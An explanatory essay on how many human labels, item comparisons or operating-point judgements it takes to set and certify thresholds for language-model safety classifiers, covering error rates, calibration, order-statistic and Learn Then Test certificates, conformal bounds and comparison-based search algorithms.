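# The cost of human preference labels for calibrating safety classifiers

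## What a safety threshold is and which human judgements can set it

Operators of chatbots and other language-model products commonly run a safety classifier alongside the main model. The classifier reads a prompt or a response and returns a score, usually between 0 and 1, that rises with the evidence of harm. Llama Guard, WildGuard and ShieldGemma are open examples. The operator also picks a threshold, and the system blocks or flags any item that scores at or above it. Lowering the threshold lets less harm through but blocks more innocent requests.

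The right threshold depends on which items people count as harmful and how many wrongful blocks they would accept to stop one more harmful item, so an operator cannot determine it from the scores alone. People have to supply both judgements, one question at a time and usually for pay. The cost of a well-chosen threshold therefore depends largely on the number and kind of questions they answer.

### From a score to error rates

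scikit-learn's *Tuning the decision threshold for class prediction*, a guide to an open-source machine-learning library, splits classification into a prediction problem (what is the chance of rain?) and a decision problem (should I take an umbrella?). By default the library decides at a probability of 0.5, which the guide considers a poor choice for most uses. In one of its illustrations, a model tuned to an insurance company's own measure of utility flags cases at a probability of about 0.02. The guide also warns against tuning a threshold on the data that trained the classifier, because of the risk of overfitting. The labels that set a threshold therefore come on top of the labels that trained the model.

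Suppose that 10,000 messages arrive, that 100 of them are harmful, and that the system blocks everything scoring 0.7 or more. The counts here are invented:

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 90 | 198 | 288 |
| Allowed | 10 | 9,702 | 9,712 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The base rate is the share of all traffic that is harmful, 100 in 10,000, or 1%. The miss rate is the share of harmful items that the classifier allows, 10 in 100, or 10%. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless items that it blocks, 198 in 9,900, or 2%. The false omission rate is the share of allowed items that are harmful, 10 in 9,712, or about 0.1%.

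Overall accuracy is nearly useless here. The classifier in the table is right 97.9% of the time, but a system that allowed every message would be right 99% of the time. Even on test sets with equal numbers of harmful and harmless items, accuracy doesn't distinguish false alarms from missed harmful items. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) tested general-purpose language models as moderators on a balanced set of about 1,400 items from seven benchmarks. Llama-3.1-8B raised false alarms on 85% of harmless items and missed 8% of harmful ones, while OLMo-2-7B raised false alarms on 10% and missed 54%.

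The miss rate and the false omission rate both measure harm that gets through, and they are easy to confuse. The miss rate does not depend on how common harm is, as long as the harmful items stay alike, but the false omission rate depends on it heavily. If half the traffic were harmful, the classifier in the table would have a false omission rate of 9.3% instead of 0.1%, with the same threshold, miss rate and false alarm rate. Messoudi and Mansar (2026), in *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models*, chose thresholds to keep the false omission rate under budgets of 5% to 50%, on moderation and safety test sets that were 44% to 67% harmful. If only 1% of traffic were harmful, an operator who blocked nothing would have a false omission rate of 1% and would meet even the strictest of those budgets.

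Error rates should also come from direct counts at the threshold in use. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) re-examined a public implementation of text-similarity guardrails that estimated error rates by interpolating between points on a curve. For one simple classifier, the reported false alarm rate at a threshold of 0.5 was 50%, but a direct count found 23 false alarms in 1,500 harmless items, or 1.5%.

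### Two meanings of calibration

Engineers use "calibration" for two jobs. Threshold calibration uses human judgements to choose a threshold that meets a stated error target. Probability calibration adjusts the scores until they behave as probabilities, so that about 80% of the items with a predicted probability near 0.8 should turn out positive (scikit-learn, *Probability calibration*).

Calibration is usually measured by expected calibration error. The analyst sorts items into bins by the model's confidence, compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct predictions, and averages the gaps, weighted by bin size. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) applied this measure to safety classifiers. A classifier can be well calibrated and still make poor decisions, or the reverse. In *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), for example, Qwen3Guard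 separated harmful from harmless items well but had comparatively high calibration error.

Hu's experiment with temperature scaling shows that calibrating scores is a separate job from setting a threshold. Temperature scaling divides the log-odds of every score by one fitted number, the temperature, which pulls overconfident scores towards 0.5. It cut calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0 across the general-purpose models, but it kept the items in the same order and changed no decisions at a threshold of 0.5. An operator using a different threshold has to move it to match the new scores, which keeps the error rates exactly as they were. For example, at a temperature of 2.7, the value that suited OLMo-2-7B, a score of 0.90 becomes 0.69, so a threshold left at 0.8 would allow some items that it used to block.

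In principle, exactly calibrated probabilities would make labels for setting the threshold almost unnecessary. Messoudi and Mansar prove that the false omission rate then cannot exceed the threshold, because every allowed item has a chance of harm below it. An operator could also estimate the miss rate without labels, by adding up the probabilities of the allowed items and dividing by the sum over all traffic.

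Real scores can fall well short of perfect calibration. Messoudi and Mansar tested Jev, a commercial model that returns decision scores instead of text and whose developer advertises well-calibrated probabilities. Its calibration error was 0.034 on one moderation dataset and 0.183 on another. If its scores were perfectly calibrated, a threshold of 0.15 would keep the false omission rate at or below 15%. The actual rate at that threshold was 3.3% on the first dataset and 20.8% on the second.

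The problem is worse when the harm is rare. In the table, 10 of the 9,712 allowed messages are harmful, an average chance of about 0.001 each. If the scores of the allowed messages were too low by only 0.001 on average, about 20 harmful messages would get through instead of 10, and the true miss rate would be 18%. The comparison is rough because calibration error averages over all scores, but Jev's better figure is 34 times as large as this error, so somebody has to look at the messages themselves.

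### Three kinds of judgement

A direct label is one rater's verdict on a single item, such as a yes or no answer to "Under the written policy, is this message harmful?" These labels fill the cells of the table, so they can be used to estimate any of the rates. They do not always give a clear yes or no. In *SEA-SafeguardBench*, Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues (2025) had four annotators label each prompt and response in a set about Southeast Asian taboos, and introduced a third label, "sensitive", for items without a clear majority. They then counted sensitive prompts as safe and sensitive responses as harmful because existing classifiers output only two classes, so a threshold fitted to these labels depends on that choice.

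An item comparison is one rater's answer to a question such as: "Which of these two messages is more harmful?" The standard way to turn many such answers into a scale is the Bradley–Terry model. It gives every item a hidden score *s* and makes the chance of one item winning a comparison a logistic function of the difference:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

If message A has a hidden score of 2.0 and message B has a hidden score of 0.5, the difference is 1.5, and raters should pick A as more harmful about 82 times in 100. These hidden scores describe the raters' answers and are separate from the classifier's scores. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a statistical survey of how developers train models on such comparisons, describes an extension that multiplies the difference by a reliability number for each rater. A rater with half the standard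 reliability would pick A only 68 times in 100.

The survey also points out that comparisons identify only differences between scores. Adding 3 to both messages' scores leaves the chance at 82%. The answers would look the same whether both messages were atrocious or both were harmless, which is a problem when the data is used to decide where blocking begins.

In an operating-point comparison, a person chooses between two mixes of errors without reading any messages. A question might be: "Of 10,000 messages, 100 are harmful. Setting A allows 10 of the harmful ones and blocks 198 harmless ones. Setting B allows 5 harmful ones and blocks 600 harmless ones. Which do you prefer?" *Performance Metric Elicitation from Pairwise Classifier Comparisons* (Hiranandani, Boodaghians and colleagues, 2018) formalised the idea, using a doctor as an example. She may be unable to say how many times worse a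 missed cancer is than a false alarm, but she can say which of two diagnostic classifiers she prefers, and her answers reveal the ratio.

There is slight evidence that ordinary people can answer such questions. *Classification Performance Metric Elicitation and its Applications* (2022) describes a study with ten subjects, half of them without machine-learning expertise. The study estimated each subject's trade-off from a first round of questions, then checked the estimate by having the subject compare fifteen more random pairs. A harder requirement is that somebody must already know how many harmful messages Setting A allows, and that number comes from direct labels.

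### Local and tail targets

Two quite different goals can stand behind a request for "the right threshold".

A local target is the score at which an item has a given chance of being harmful. It follows from the costs of the two errors. If an item has chance *p* of being harmful, allowing it carries an expected cost of *p* times the cost of a miss, and blocking it carries (1 − *p*) times the cost of a false alarm. Blocking is the cheaper action once *p* reaches

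cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss),

which is the rule Hiranandani and colleagues derive for any performance measure that simply adds up weighted outcomes. If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the operator should block at a 1-in-11 chance of harm. Somebody who prefers Setting B above accepts 402 more wrongful blocks to stop 5 more harmful messages, about 80 for each, and so by the same rule should want to block anything with a chance of harm above roughly 1.2%. Operating-point comparisons can fix *p* in this way. Finding the score that corresponds to *p* still takes direct labels, though mostly of items near the candidate threshold.

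A tail target concerns the miss rate, which is the share of all harmful items that score below the threshold. Labels near the threshold cannot determine it. Suppose half of the messages scoring 0.6 are harmful on each of two platforms, so labels near that score give the same result on both. A threshold of 0.6 could still miss 5% of harmful messages on the first platform and 40% on the second, where the missed messages are spread thinly among thousands of harmless ones with low scores.

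*Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026), a study of formal guarantees for guardrail classifiers, gives its classifiers two thresholds. The first maximises the Youden index, which minimises the sum of the miss rate and the false alarm rate. At a base rate of 1%, this gives each harmful item 99 times the weight of each harmless one. The second, the "pessimistic" threshold, is the lowest score among all known harmful items, so the classifier flags every one of them. This is the strictest form of tail target, and it is fragile because a single harmless item that a rater mislabels as harmful can greatly lower the threshold, and a new harmful message may score lower than any in the dataset.

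### What the judgements cost

Any of the three kinds of judgement has a price that follows from one identity:

cost = queries × raters per query × minutes per judgement × pay per minute + cost of training and checking raters

If three raters each label 1,000 items directly, at half a minute per judgement, the work takes 1,500 minutes, or 25 paid hours, before any training. The factors in this calculation depend on one another. An item comparison requires the rater to read two texts instead of one, so a method that halves the number of queries may save no time at all. Adding a second or third rater per item multiplies the labelling cost and protects against individual error, but does not increase the number of items labelled. Training and checking cost about the same for 200 judgements as for 2,000, so they make up a larger share of the cost of small studies. Operating-point comparisons appear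 nearly free under this formula only if the labels used to calculate the displayed counts are paid for from another budget.

### A running example

Suppose an operator has a working classifier, stable traffic of which 1% is harmful, and raters who, for now, are assumed to make no mistakes. The operator wants a miss rate of at most 5% with 95% confidence, which is called a tail target. The confidence level accounts for chance in sampling. If the operator repeated the whole procedure on fresh samples, they should approve a threshold with a true miss rate above 5% no more than 5% of the time. A statement of this kind derived from a finite sample is called a certificate.

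The threshold of 0.7 in the table would fail because its miss rate is 10%. But the operator does not have the table. The system's logs record 288 blocked messages and 9,712 allowed ones, and do not show how many in each group are harmful. To find out, the operator would have to pay people to read messages, and a rater who read 1,000 randomly chosen allowed messages would find, on average, only one harmful message.

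## Theory: how many randomly drawn labels fix a threshold

The operator in the running example wants a threshold that misses at most 5% of harmful messages. To be 95% confident of meeting that target, the operator needs a safety margin, because a threshold that just meets it in a sample is about as likely to be slightly too loose as slightly too strict. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, simulated 1,000 datasets of 1,000 items each and took the highest threshold that missed no more than 5% of the harmful items in each. Only about half of these thresholds had a true error rate within the target. Cross-validation, which averages the error over five parts of the data, did no better.

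### The order-statistic rule

Tong and colleagues derive the margin from the order statistics of the scores (the lowest score in a sample, the second lowest, and so on). In the simplest version of their rule, the operator draws *n* harmful messages at random and sets the threshold at their lowest score.

To see how often this goes wrong, let *t* be the score that exactly 5% of all harmful traffic falls below. A threshold above *t* misses too much, and any other threshold meets the target. The operator doesn't know *t*, but the lowest of the *n* scores can only lie above *t* if all *n* messages scored above it. Each message does so with a chance of 95%, so the chance that all of them do is 0.95^n. For a general target α,

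P(miss rate > α) = (1 − α)^n

This is exact if no two messages share a score, and an upper limit if some do. To keep the chance of failure at or below δ, the operator needs

n ≥ log δ / log(1 − α)

With α = 5% and δ = 5% (95% confidence), the minimum is 59 harmful examples, which leave a 4.8% chance of failure, while 58 leave 5.1%. At 90% confidence, the minimum is 45. (The 2016 paper prints 45 for a 10% target at 95% confidence, but its own formula gives 29 for that case.) The calculation doesn't depend on the classifier's quality, so a poor classifier gets the same certificate, but at a threshold that blocks far more harmless messages.

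The operator can also set the threshold at the second-lowest score, which tolerates one miss in the sample. This fails if at most one of the *n* messages scores below *t*, which has a chance of

0.95^n + n × 0.05 × 0.95^(n−1)

This expression first falls below 5% at *n* = 93. The extra 34 examples allow a less strict threshold. With 59 examples and no misses, the true miss rate averages 1 in 60, or 1.7%, which is much lower than the operator asked for, and a threshold that strict causes unnecessary wrongful blocks.

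The rule is still a standard tool. *Tensor Neyman-Pearson Classification* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses it with a default target of 10% at 90% confidence, for which 22 examples are enough.

### "Zero misses" on the data seen

A threshold set at the lowest observed harmful score misses no harmful items in the sample, but it can miss some in new traffic. *Beyond Red-Teaming* sets its "pessimistic" threshold this way from 100 harmful test items, and claims zero misses only on the observed dataset. If those 100 items were random draws from harmful traffic, the order-statistic rule would give 95% confidence that the miss rate is at most 3%. The expected miss rate would be about 1%, or 100 misses in 10,000 harmful items.

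The study's larger collection of 10,000 harmful items contains misses. Some known-harmful items scored between 0.002 and 0.070, below the three classifiers' pessimistic thresholds of 0.13, 0.15 and 0.80.

The pessimistic threshold also produced many more false alarms than the threshold with the best Youden index for two of the classifiers. Per 100 harmless items, false alarms rose from 6 to 59 for BERT and from 25 to 83 for GPT-2. For Llama-3.1-8B, the two thresholds were the same and produced 3 false alarms per 100 harmless items.

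### The base-rate multiplier

At a base rate of 1%, raters find one harmful message per 100 random messages on average, so finding 59 harmful examples takes about 5,900 labels. To be 95% sure of finding 59, an operator needs about 7,200. The average number of labels is the required number of harmful examples divided by the base rate. For 59 examples, that is 118 labels in a test set that is half harmful and 59,000 in traffic with one harmful message in 1,000.

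The same shortage occurs in other fields. Tong and colleagues applied their rule to forecasts of state-led mass killings, using 6,365 observations of which 60 were positive, a base rate of just under 1%. Their method reserves half of the positive cases for setting the threshold, and 30 cases are too few to certify a 5% miss rate at 95% confidence.

An operator can avoid the minimum by assuming more about the data. In a lung cancer dataset used by Tong, Xia and colleagues (2018), in *Neyman-Pearson classification*, only 31 of 181 patients had the rarer cancer, about half the 59 that the order-statistic rule requires. Their alternative assumes that the measurements in each class follow a normal distribution, with the same spread and correlations in both classes. The threshold then comes from a formula, with no fixed minimum sample. This is risky for a safety classifier because the miss rate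 depends on the low-scoring tail of harmful messages, and with 31 examples an operator has almost no way of checking whether the assumed tail is right.

### Solving the running example

In the running example, the operator can draw messages at random from all traffic, both blocked and allowed, and have raters label them until they find 59 harmful ones. Finding them takes about 5,900 labels, or about 49 hours for one rater at half a minute per label. The operator then sets the threshold at the lowest score among the 59. Labelling only the 288 blocked messages would find harmful examples much faster, but it would find none of those that the current threshold misses.

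More labels allow a higher threshold, as the following calculations for a 5% miss rate at 95% confidence show:

| Misses tolerated in the sample | Harmful examples | Average labels at a 1% base rate | Average true miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 5,900 | 1.7% |
| 1 | 93 | 9,300 | 2.1% |
| 4 | 181 | 18,100 | 2.7% |
| 9 | 311 | 31,100 | 3.2% |

Whether the later rows are worth paying for depends on how many harmless messages score just above the lowest harmful ones. The operator can judge this without more labels by checking the logs for the share of all traffic that scores above any given threshold. When only 1% of traffic is harmful, nearly all of a large blocked share must be harmless.

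The operator has to choose a row before labelling starts. An operator who tries the first row, finds that the threshold blocks too much, and moves on to the second runs the risk of a bad threshold twice, and the total risk can exceed 5%. Splitting the 5% evenly between the two attempts would restore the guarantee, but the first attempt would then need 72 harmful examples instead of 59.

### Learn Then Test

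The order-statistic rule relies on the fact that raising the threshold can never lower the miss rate. The false omission rate is less orderly. Raising the threshold may let through a band of mostly harmless messages, which dilutes the harm among the allowed ones. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, developed a procedure that doesn't need the error rate to move in one direction. For a single threshold, it works as follows:

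1. Before looking at the calibration labels, write down a list of candidate thresholds and an order for testing them, starting with those most likely to meet the target. For a miss-rate target, that means the lowest thresholds first.
2. At the first candidate, count the errors among the relevant examples and calculate a p-value, the chance of seeing so few errors if the true error rate were exactly α.
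3. If the p-value is at most δ, certify the candidate and test the next one.
4. Stop at the first failure. Any certified candidate is safe to use, so choose the one that blocks least.

With *K* errors among *n* examples, the p-value is a sum of binomial probabilities:

p = Σ (from k = 0 to K) C(n, k) α^k (1 − α)^(n−k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways of choosing *k* examples from *n*. Suppose an operator has 200 harmful examples, a 5% miss-rate target and δ = 5%. The counts of misses are invented:

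| Candidate threshold | Misses among 200 | p-value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.00004 | certified |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.0004 | certified |
| 0.3 | 3 | 0.009 | certified |
| 0.4 | 4 | 0.026 | certified |
| 0.5 | 7 | 0.21 | failed, stop |

The operator uses a threshold of 0.4. At 0.5 the observed miss rate is 3.5%, but a classifier with a true miss rate of 5% would show an observed rate that low or lower 21% of the time.

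Testing several thresholds normally raises the chance that a bad one passes by luck. Testing them in a fixed order and stopping at the first failure avoids this problem. A bad threshold can then be certified only if the first bad one on the list passes, and the chance of that is at most δ. The usual alternative, the Bonferroni correction, divides δ by the number of candidates. With 100 candidates, each would have to pass at 0.05% instead of 5%, and the minimum number of harmful examples would rise from 59 to 149.

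When there are no errors, the p-value reduces to (1 − α)^n, so Learn Then Test has the same minimum sample size as the order-statistic rule, log δ / log(1 − α). Messoudi and Mansar apply it to the false omission rate, where *n* is the number of allowed items. At α = 5% and δ = 10%, a threshold needs at least 45 allowed items to pass, even if none is harmful. The lowest candidate thresholds may allow fewer than 45, which would make them fail and stop the procedure at once, so Messoudi and Mansar skip them. If no candidate passes, their system blocks everything.

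The procedure can also enforce two limits together, such as a miss rate of at most 5% and a false alarm rate of at most 2%. The operator calculates a p-value for each limit and uses the larger one. The testing order is harder to choose because the lowest thresholds will usually break the false alarm limit. There may also be no threshold that meets both limits.

Confirming a threshold already in use takes more labels than choosing a new one. Suppose an existing threshold has a true miss rate of 3%, which is below the target. A sample of 59 harmful examples would confirm the threshold only if it contained no misses, which would happen 17% of the time. To confirm it 80% of the time, the operator would need a little over 600 harmful examples, or more than 60,000 random labels at a 1% base rate.

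### Guarantees on average

Some methods give a weaker guarantee but need fewer examples. *ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) sets thresholds for phishing detectors using conformal prediction, a family of methods based on how a new score ranks among old ones. It flags a new email only if its score ranks in roughly the top 1% alongside a calibration sample of 2,000 legitimate emails. The chance of flagging a legitimate email is then at most 1%, averaged over all the calibration samples the operator might have drawn.

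An operator has only one sample, and the threshold set from it may be worse than average. By the binomial formula, assuming no tied scores, about 47% of possible samples of 2,000 legitimate emails give a threshold with a true false alarm rate above 1%. The method lets 19 of the 2,000 emails score above the threshold, but certifying a rate of at most 1% with 95% confidence would allow only 12.

The average guarantee requires 19 harmful examples for a 5% miss rate, or about 1,900 labels at a 1% base rate. The true miss rate would still exceed 5% for 38% of such samples. The guarantee may be acceptable to someone who sets thresholds for hundreds of separate products and cares about the average across them, but it gives little reassurance to an operator with one product.

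Tied scores also limit all of these methods. In the study by Bista and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4 returned only 11 different scores for the whole collection of emails. With so few scores, a threshold can move only in large steps, and an operator may have to accept a much stricter setting than the target requires. More labels do not help, because they cannot separate messages with the same score.

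### A bound for every threshold at once

An operator may not want to commit to a target in advance. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality covers this case. It limits the gap between a curve estimated from *n* independent examples and the true curve, at every point simultaneously:

P(largest gap > ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²)

For a gap of at most 5 percentage points with 95% confidence, *n* must be at least ln(40) / (2 × 0.05²), or about 738. With 738 harmful examples, the operator knows the miss rate at every threshold to within 5 points and can inspect the whole curve before choosing one. The same number of harmless examples gives the same precision for the false alarm rate. At a 1% base rate, harmless examples are easy to find, but finding 738 harmful ones takes about 73,800 labels.

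The uniform bound is a poor way to certify a low miss rate. Its margin is 5 points at every threshold, so a threshold can meet a 5% target only if it misses none of the 738 examples. The order-statistic rule would allow about 26 misses in the same sample. Angelopoulos and colleagues built a more refined uniform bound and still found its practical performance "quite poor", which they said was because it solves a harder problem than the task requires. The uniform bound is better suited to comparing broad trade-offs, where an error of 5 points is tolerable.

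### The error measure changes the bill

All the minimums so far come from one formula. At 95% confidence, it gives roughly 3/α examples with no errors. The type of example differs between error measures, however, and so does the cost of finding it. The table assumes a 1% base rate:

| Target | Minimum with no errors | Average labels |
|---|---|---|
| Miss rate ≤ 5% | 59 harmful | 5,900 |
| Miss rate ≤ 1% | 299 harmful | 29,900 |
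| False alarm rate ≤ 1% | 299 harmless | 302 |
| False alarm rate ≤ 0.1% | 2,995 harmless | 3,025 |
| False omission rate ≤ 5% | 59 allowed | 59 |

A false alarm target of 0.1% takes about half as many labels as a miss-rate target of 5%, even though it is 50 times as strict, because 99 of every 100 random messages are harmless. The 5,900 labels collected for the miss rate would also include enough harmless messages to test the false alarm target, though few classifiers may have a threshold that meets both targets.

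Certifying the false omission target takes few labels because, at this base rate, even a system that allows every message, and so misses every harmful one, meets it. To certify a 5% false omission rate for such a system, the operator could label 153 random messages and accept up to three harmful ones. The system would pass this test 93% of the time.

A stricter false omission target removes both the anomaly and the saving. In the running example, a 5% miss rate means allowing about 5 harmful messages in 10,000, a false omission rate of about 0.05%. Certifying that rate requires labeling at least 5,990 allowed messages and finding none harmful, which is close to the original 5,900.

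### Assumptions behind the guarantees

These calculations assume that the examples are independent random draws from the traffic the threshold will face. If one user sends 30 versions of the same attack, those 30 messages provide little more information than one, even though they fill about half the quota of 59. Ready-made examples may not represent that traffic. Bista and colleagues point out that their confirmed-legitimate emails are not a random sample, since some passed automatically, analysts reviewed others, and customers confirmed the rest. Harmful messages from user reports or public attack collections are not random samples either. An operator can gather 59 of them in an afternoon, but the certificate would cover only traffic that resembles the collection.

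The labels also have to be correct. Harmless messages that raters wrongly mark as harmful lower this threshold, just as they lower the pessimistic one. Because harm is rare, even a low error rate matters. If 1% of messages are harmful, raters who wrongly mark just 1% of harmless messages as harmful would produce 99 false examples for every 100 real ones. *Asymmetric error control under imperfect supervision* (2021) adjusts the order-statistic rule to remove the resulting excess caution when the analyst knows something about the rate of wrong labels. It is more dangerous for raters to overlook subtle harmful messages with low scores, because the hardest cases then disappear from the sample and the certificate overstates the protection.

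Finally, the guarantee assumes that the traffic and the classifier stay the same. According to Bista and colleagues, if the probability of any event differs by at most ε between the calibration data and later traffic, the bound on the error rate rises from α to α + ε. Likewise, a shift of 3 percentage points among harmful messages could turn a 5% miss-rate guarantee into one of 8%. They also recommend collecting a fresh calibration set after every update to the classifier. The operator in the running example would then need another 5,900 labels on average for each update.

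## Theory: what comparing two items adds, and what it cannot supply

At a 1% base rate, finding 59 harmful messages takes about 5,900 direct labels. Asking raters which of two messages is more harmful might save money if such questions are quicker or easier to answer. Enough comparisons will rank a set of messages from least to most harmful, but they will not show where in the ranking harm begins, because they reveal only differences between messages. Some direct labels therefore remain necessary however many comparisons the raters make, as Xu, Chen and colleagues (2020) point out in *Thresholding Bandit Problem with Both Duels and Pulls*.

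### Sorting and searching without errors

Suppose an operator wants to know which of 1,000 messages are harmful, and the raters never make mistakes. Sorting *n* messages by harmfulness takes about n × log₂ n comparisons, or about 10,000 here. A rater then labels the message in the middle of the order. If it is harmful, so is every message ranked above it, and the boundary between harmful and harmless messages is in the lower half. The rater next labels the middle message of that half, and so on. Each label halves the range, so ten labels are enough.

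This binary search saves 990 direct labels, but the sorting requires 10,000 comparisons. The method saves money only if a comparison costs less than about a tenth as much as a label.

A full sort is also wasteful, as Cui and Sato (2020), in *Active Classification with Uncertainty Comparison Queries*, object. The operator needs to know on which side of the boundary each message falls, and its rank among the other harmless messages is irrelevant. A cheaper routine labels one random message, compares all the others with it, and drops those whose side is now known. If the first message is harmful, for example, every message that is more harmful drops out. The routine then repeats with the rest. The averages for this routine depend on where the boundary lies:

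| Method for 1,000 messages | Comparisons | Direct labels |
|---|---|---|
| Label every message | 0 | 1,000 |
| Sort, then binary search | about 10,000 | 10 |
| Compare with random reference messages | 2,000 to 3,400 | 7 to 14 |

No method can do much better than this. If we draw a line between every two messages that a rater has compared, the lines join the messages into groups. A group with no direct label could be entirely harmful or entirely harmless, so each group needs at least one label. The 1,000 messages start as 1,000 separate groups, and one comparison can merge at most two of them, so saving a label takes at least one comparison. Unless the operator knows something else about the messages, comparisons can make the questions cheaper but can't reduce their total number below 1,000.

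The same limit applies to the 5,900 messages in the running example. Comparing them with random reference messages would take about 12,400 comparisons and 14 direct labels on average. The operator would save money only if a comparison cost less than half as much as a label.

### The classifier already supplies an order

An operator with a working classifier already has the messages ordered by score. *Active classification with comparison queries* (Kane, Lovett and colleagues, 2017) introduces its subject with this case. If a single threshold separates the two classes perfectly, binary search along the scores finds it with at most log₂ n + 2 direct labels (14 for 5,900 messages), and comparisons add nothing.

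Real scores do not separate the classes perfectly, and in the running example harmful and harmless messages fall on both sides of the 0.7 threshold. A binary search would still stop at a point where a harmful message scores just above a harmless one, but there are many such points, and finding one does not establish the miss rate.

Comparisons can help only where the classifier ranks messages poorly. Even then, the benefit is indirect, because raters rank only the messages they compare and the deployed threshold applies to the classifier's scores for new messages. The operator can use the raters' better ranking to label a calibration sample or to retrain the classifier, but retraining changes the scores, so the operator must then set a new threshold.

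### Comparisons combined with other measurements

Kane and colleagues show how comparisons can greatly reduce the total number of questions when the operator has more than one measurement per item. Suppose each message has scores from two classifiers, so that it can be plotted as a point on a plane, and a straight line separates the harmful points from the harmless ones. With direct labels alone, raters may have to label almost every point in the worst case. The method of Kane and colleagues adds comparisons and works in rounds:

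1. Draw 30 points at random and have a rater label them.
2. Use at most 30 comparisons to find the harmful point and the harmless point that lie closest to the boundary line.
3. From the closest harmful point, draw the two edges of the smallest convex shape that contains all the harmful points in the sample. Every point in the cone between these edges must be harmful, because no labelled harmful point lies nearer to the line. Do the same for the harmless side.
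4. Repeat with the points that remain.

Each round has at least an even chance of settling half the remaining points, so a million points would take at most about 40 rounds on average, or 2,400 answers.

The guarantee fails once there are three measurements. Kane and colleagues construct sets of *n* points in three dimensions for which the number of questions needed grows in proportion to *n*. Their worst cases use arrangements where *n* + 1 different boundaries all give the same ordering of the points, so comparisons cannot distinguish the boundaries.

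The number of questions grows logarithmically again under extra conditions, such as a clear margin between the boundary and the nearest point. It then grows roughly as *d* × log(ρ/γ) × log *n*, where *d* is the number of measurements, ρ is the largest distance of any point from the origin and γ is the margin. Because of the factor *d*, this doesn't help with a text classifier that has thousands of features. The method also needs raters who never make mistakes and an exactly straight boundary.

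*Noise-Tolerant Interactive Learning Using Pairwise Comparisons* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) allows for wrong answers. As Cui and Sato describe it, the method sorts all the items with on the order of n log n comparisons, assumes the resulting ranking is correct, and then finds the boundary by binary search with on the order of log n direct labels.

Cui and Sato propose a method that uses no direct labels. Raters answer two questions about pairs of items: which is more likely to be positive, and which is harder to classify. The method first uses the second question to find a small group of the most uncertain items. It then uses the first question to compare every other item with that group, and takes a majority vote. By their formula, a group of 35 is enough even if raters answer the first question wrong 40% of the time.

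Asking raters which of two messages is harder to classify is a limited exception to the rule that direct labels are necessary. To answer, a rater has to consider how close each message is to the boundary between harmful and harmless, so the answers help locate that boundary, which ordinary comparisons can't do. But they locate only the boundary where a message is as likely to be harmful as harmless. An operator who wants to block at a 1-in-11 chance of harm would need something else.

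### Rank-Search

Xu and colleagues proposed the Rank-Search algorithm in 2020 to classify items when raters disagree. An item counts as harmful if a randomly chosen rater would call it harmful with probability at least one half. The algorithm can ask a rater to label one item or compare two, and it must classify all *K* items correctly with probability at least 1 − δ. An item's win rate is the probability that it is picked as more harmful than another item chosen at random. The algorithm assumes that every harmful item has a higher win rate than every harmless one. As long as this holds, comparisons within each group can be arbitrarily inconsistent.

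The algorithm alternates between rough sorting and searching:

1. Start with all items unsettled and a margin of error γ of 0.25.
2. Compare each unsettled item with randomly chosen items until its win rate is known to within γ. In the first round this takes ln(8K/δ) / γ² comparisons per item.
3. Rank the unsettled items by their observed win rates.
4. Run a binary search on this ranking. For each item the search visits, collect direct labels from different raters until the share calling it harmful is clearly above or below one half.
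5. The search ends between a harmless item and a harmful one. Classify as harmful, without any direct labels, every item whose win rate is more than 2γ above that of the harmful one. Classify as harmless every item whose win rate is more than 2γ below that of the harmless one.
6. Halve γ and repeat with the items that are still unsettled.

The main weakness of ranking the items before searching is that telling apart two nearly equal items takes a great many comparisons, even if both are obviously harmless. Interleaving ranking and searching avoids this. Xu and colleagues also tested methods that complete the ranking first, and in one simulated setting these made hundreds of millions of comparisons to rank 20 items.

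The guarantee for Rank-Search limits the number of comparisons to

32 × H × ln(4K × ln(1/g) / δ)

Here *H* is the sum of 1/gap² over the items. An item's gap measures how far its win rate is from the win rates at the boundary, and *g* is the smallest gap. Halving all the gaps roughly quadruples the bound. The bound on direct labels has a similar form, but its sum covers only the items that the binary searches visit, and the number of those items grows with log K × log(1/g).

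In favourable cases, Rank-Search greatly reduces the number of direct labels needed. Xu and colleagues give examples in which raters nearly agree about most items and very few items are controversial. Any method that uses only direct labels then needs a number of them proportional to the number of items, *K*, while Rank-Search needs a number proportional to log² *K*. Going from 1,000 to 2,000 items would double the direct labels needed by the first kind of method but add only about 21% to those needed by Rank-Search. However, the number of comparisons Rank-Search needs still grows at least in proportion to *K*.

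The totals are much less favorable than the growth rates suggest. For 1,000 items, with a gap of 0.25 for every item and δ = 5%, *H* is 1,000 × 16 = 16,000, the logarithm is about 11.6, and the bound is about 5.9 million comparisons.

Direct ratings alone would need far fewer answers. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that the average of *n* yes-or-no answers is off by 0.25 or more is at most 2e^(−2n × 0.25²). Splitting the 5% risk equally among 1,000 items allows each item 0.005%, so each needs 85 ratings, or 85,000 in total. On these figures, comparisons would save money only if each cost less than a seventieth as much as a direct rating.

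The assumed gap of 0.25 also favors the comparisons. The average win rates of the harmful and harmless groups can differ by at most about 0.5, and the bound requires roughly three gaps to fit within that difference. So with more than a few harmful items, the gaps cannot all be wider than about 1/6. At that width, the bound is about 14 million.

These are guarantees, and an actual run may need far fewer comparisons. But the first round has a fixed size. For 1,000 items and a starting margin of 0.25, it takes 192 comparisons per item, or 192,000 in all, which already exceeds the 85,000 direct ratings.

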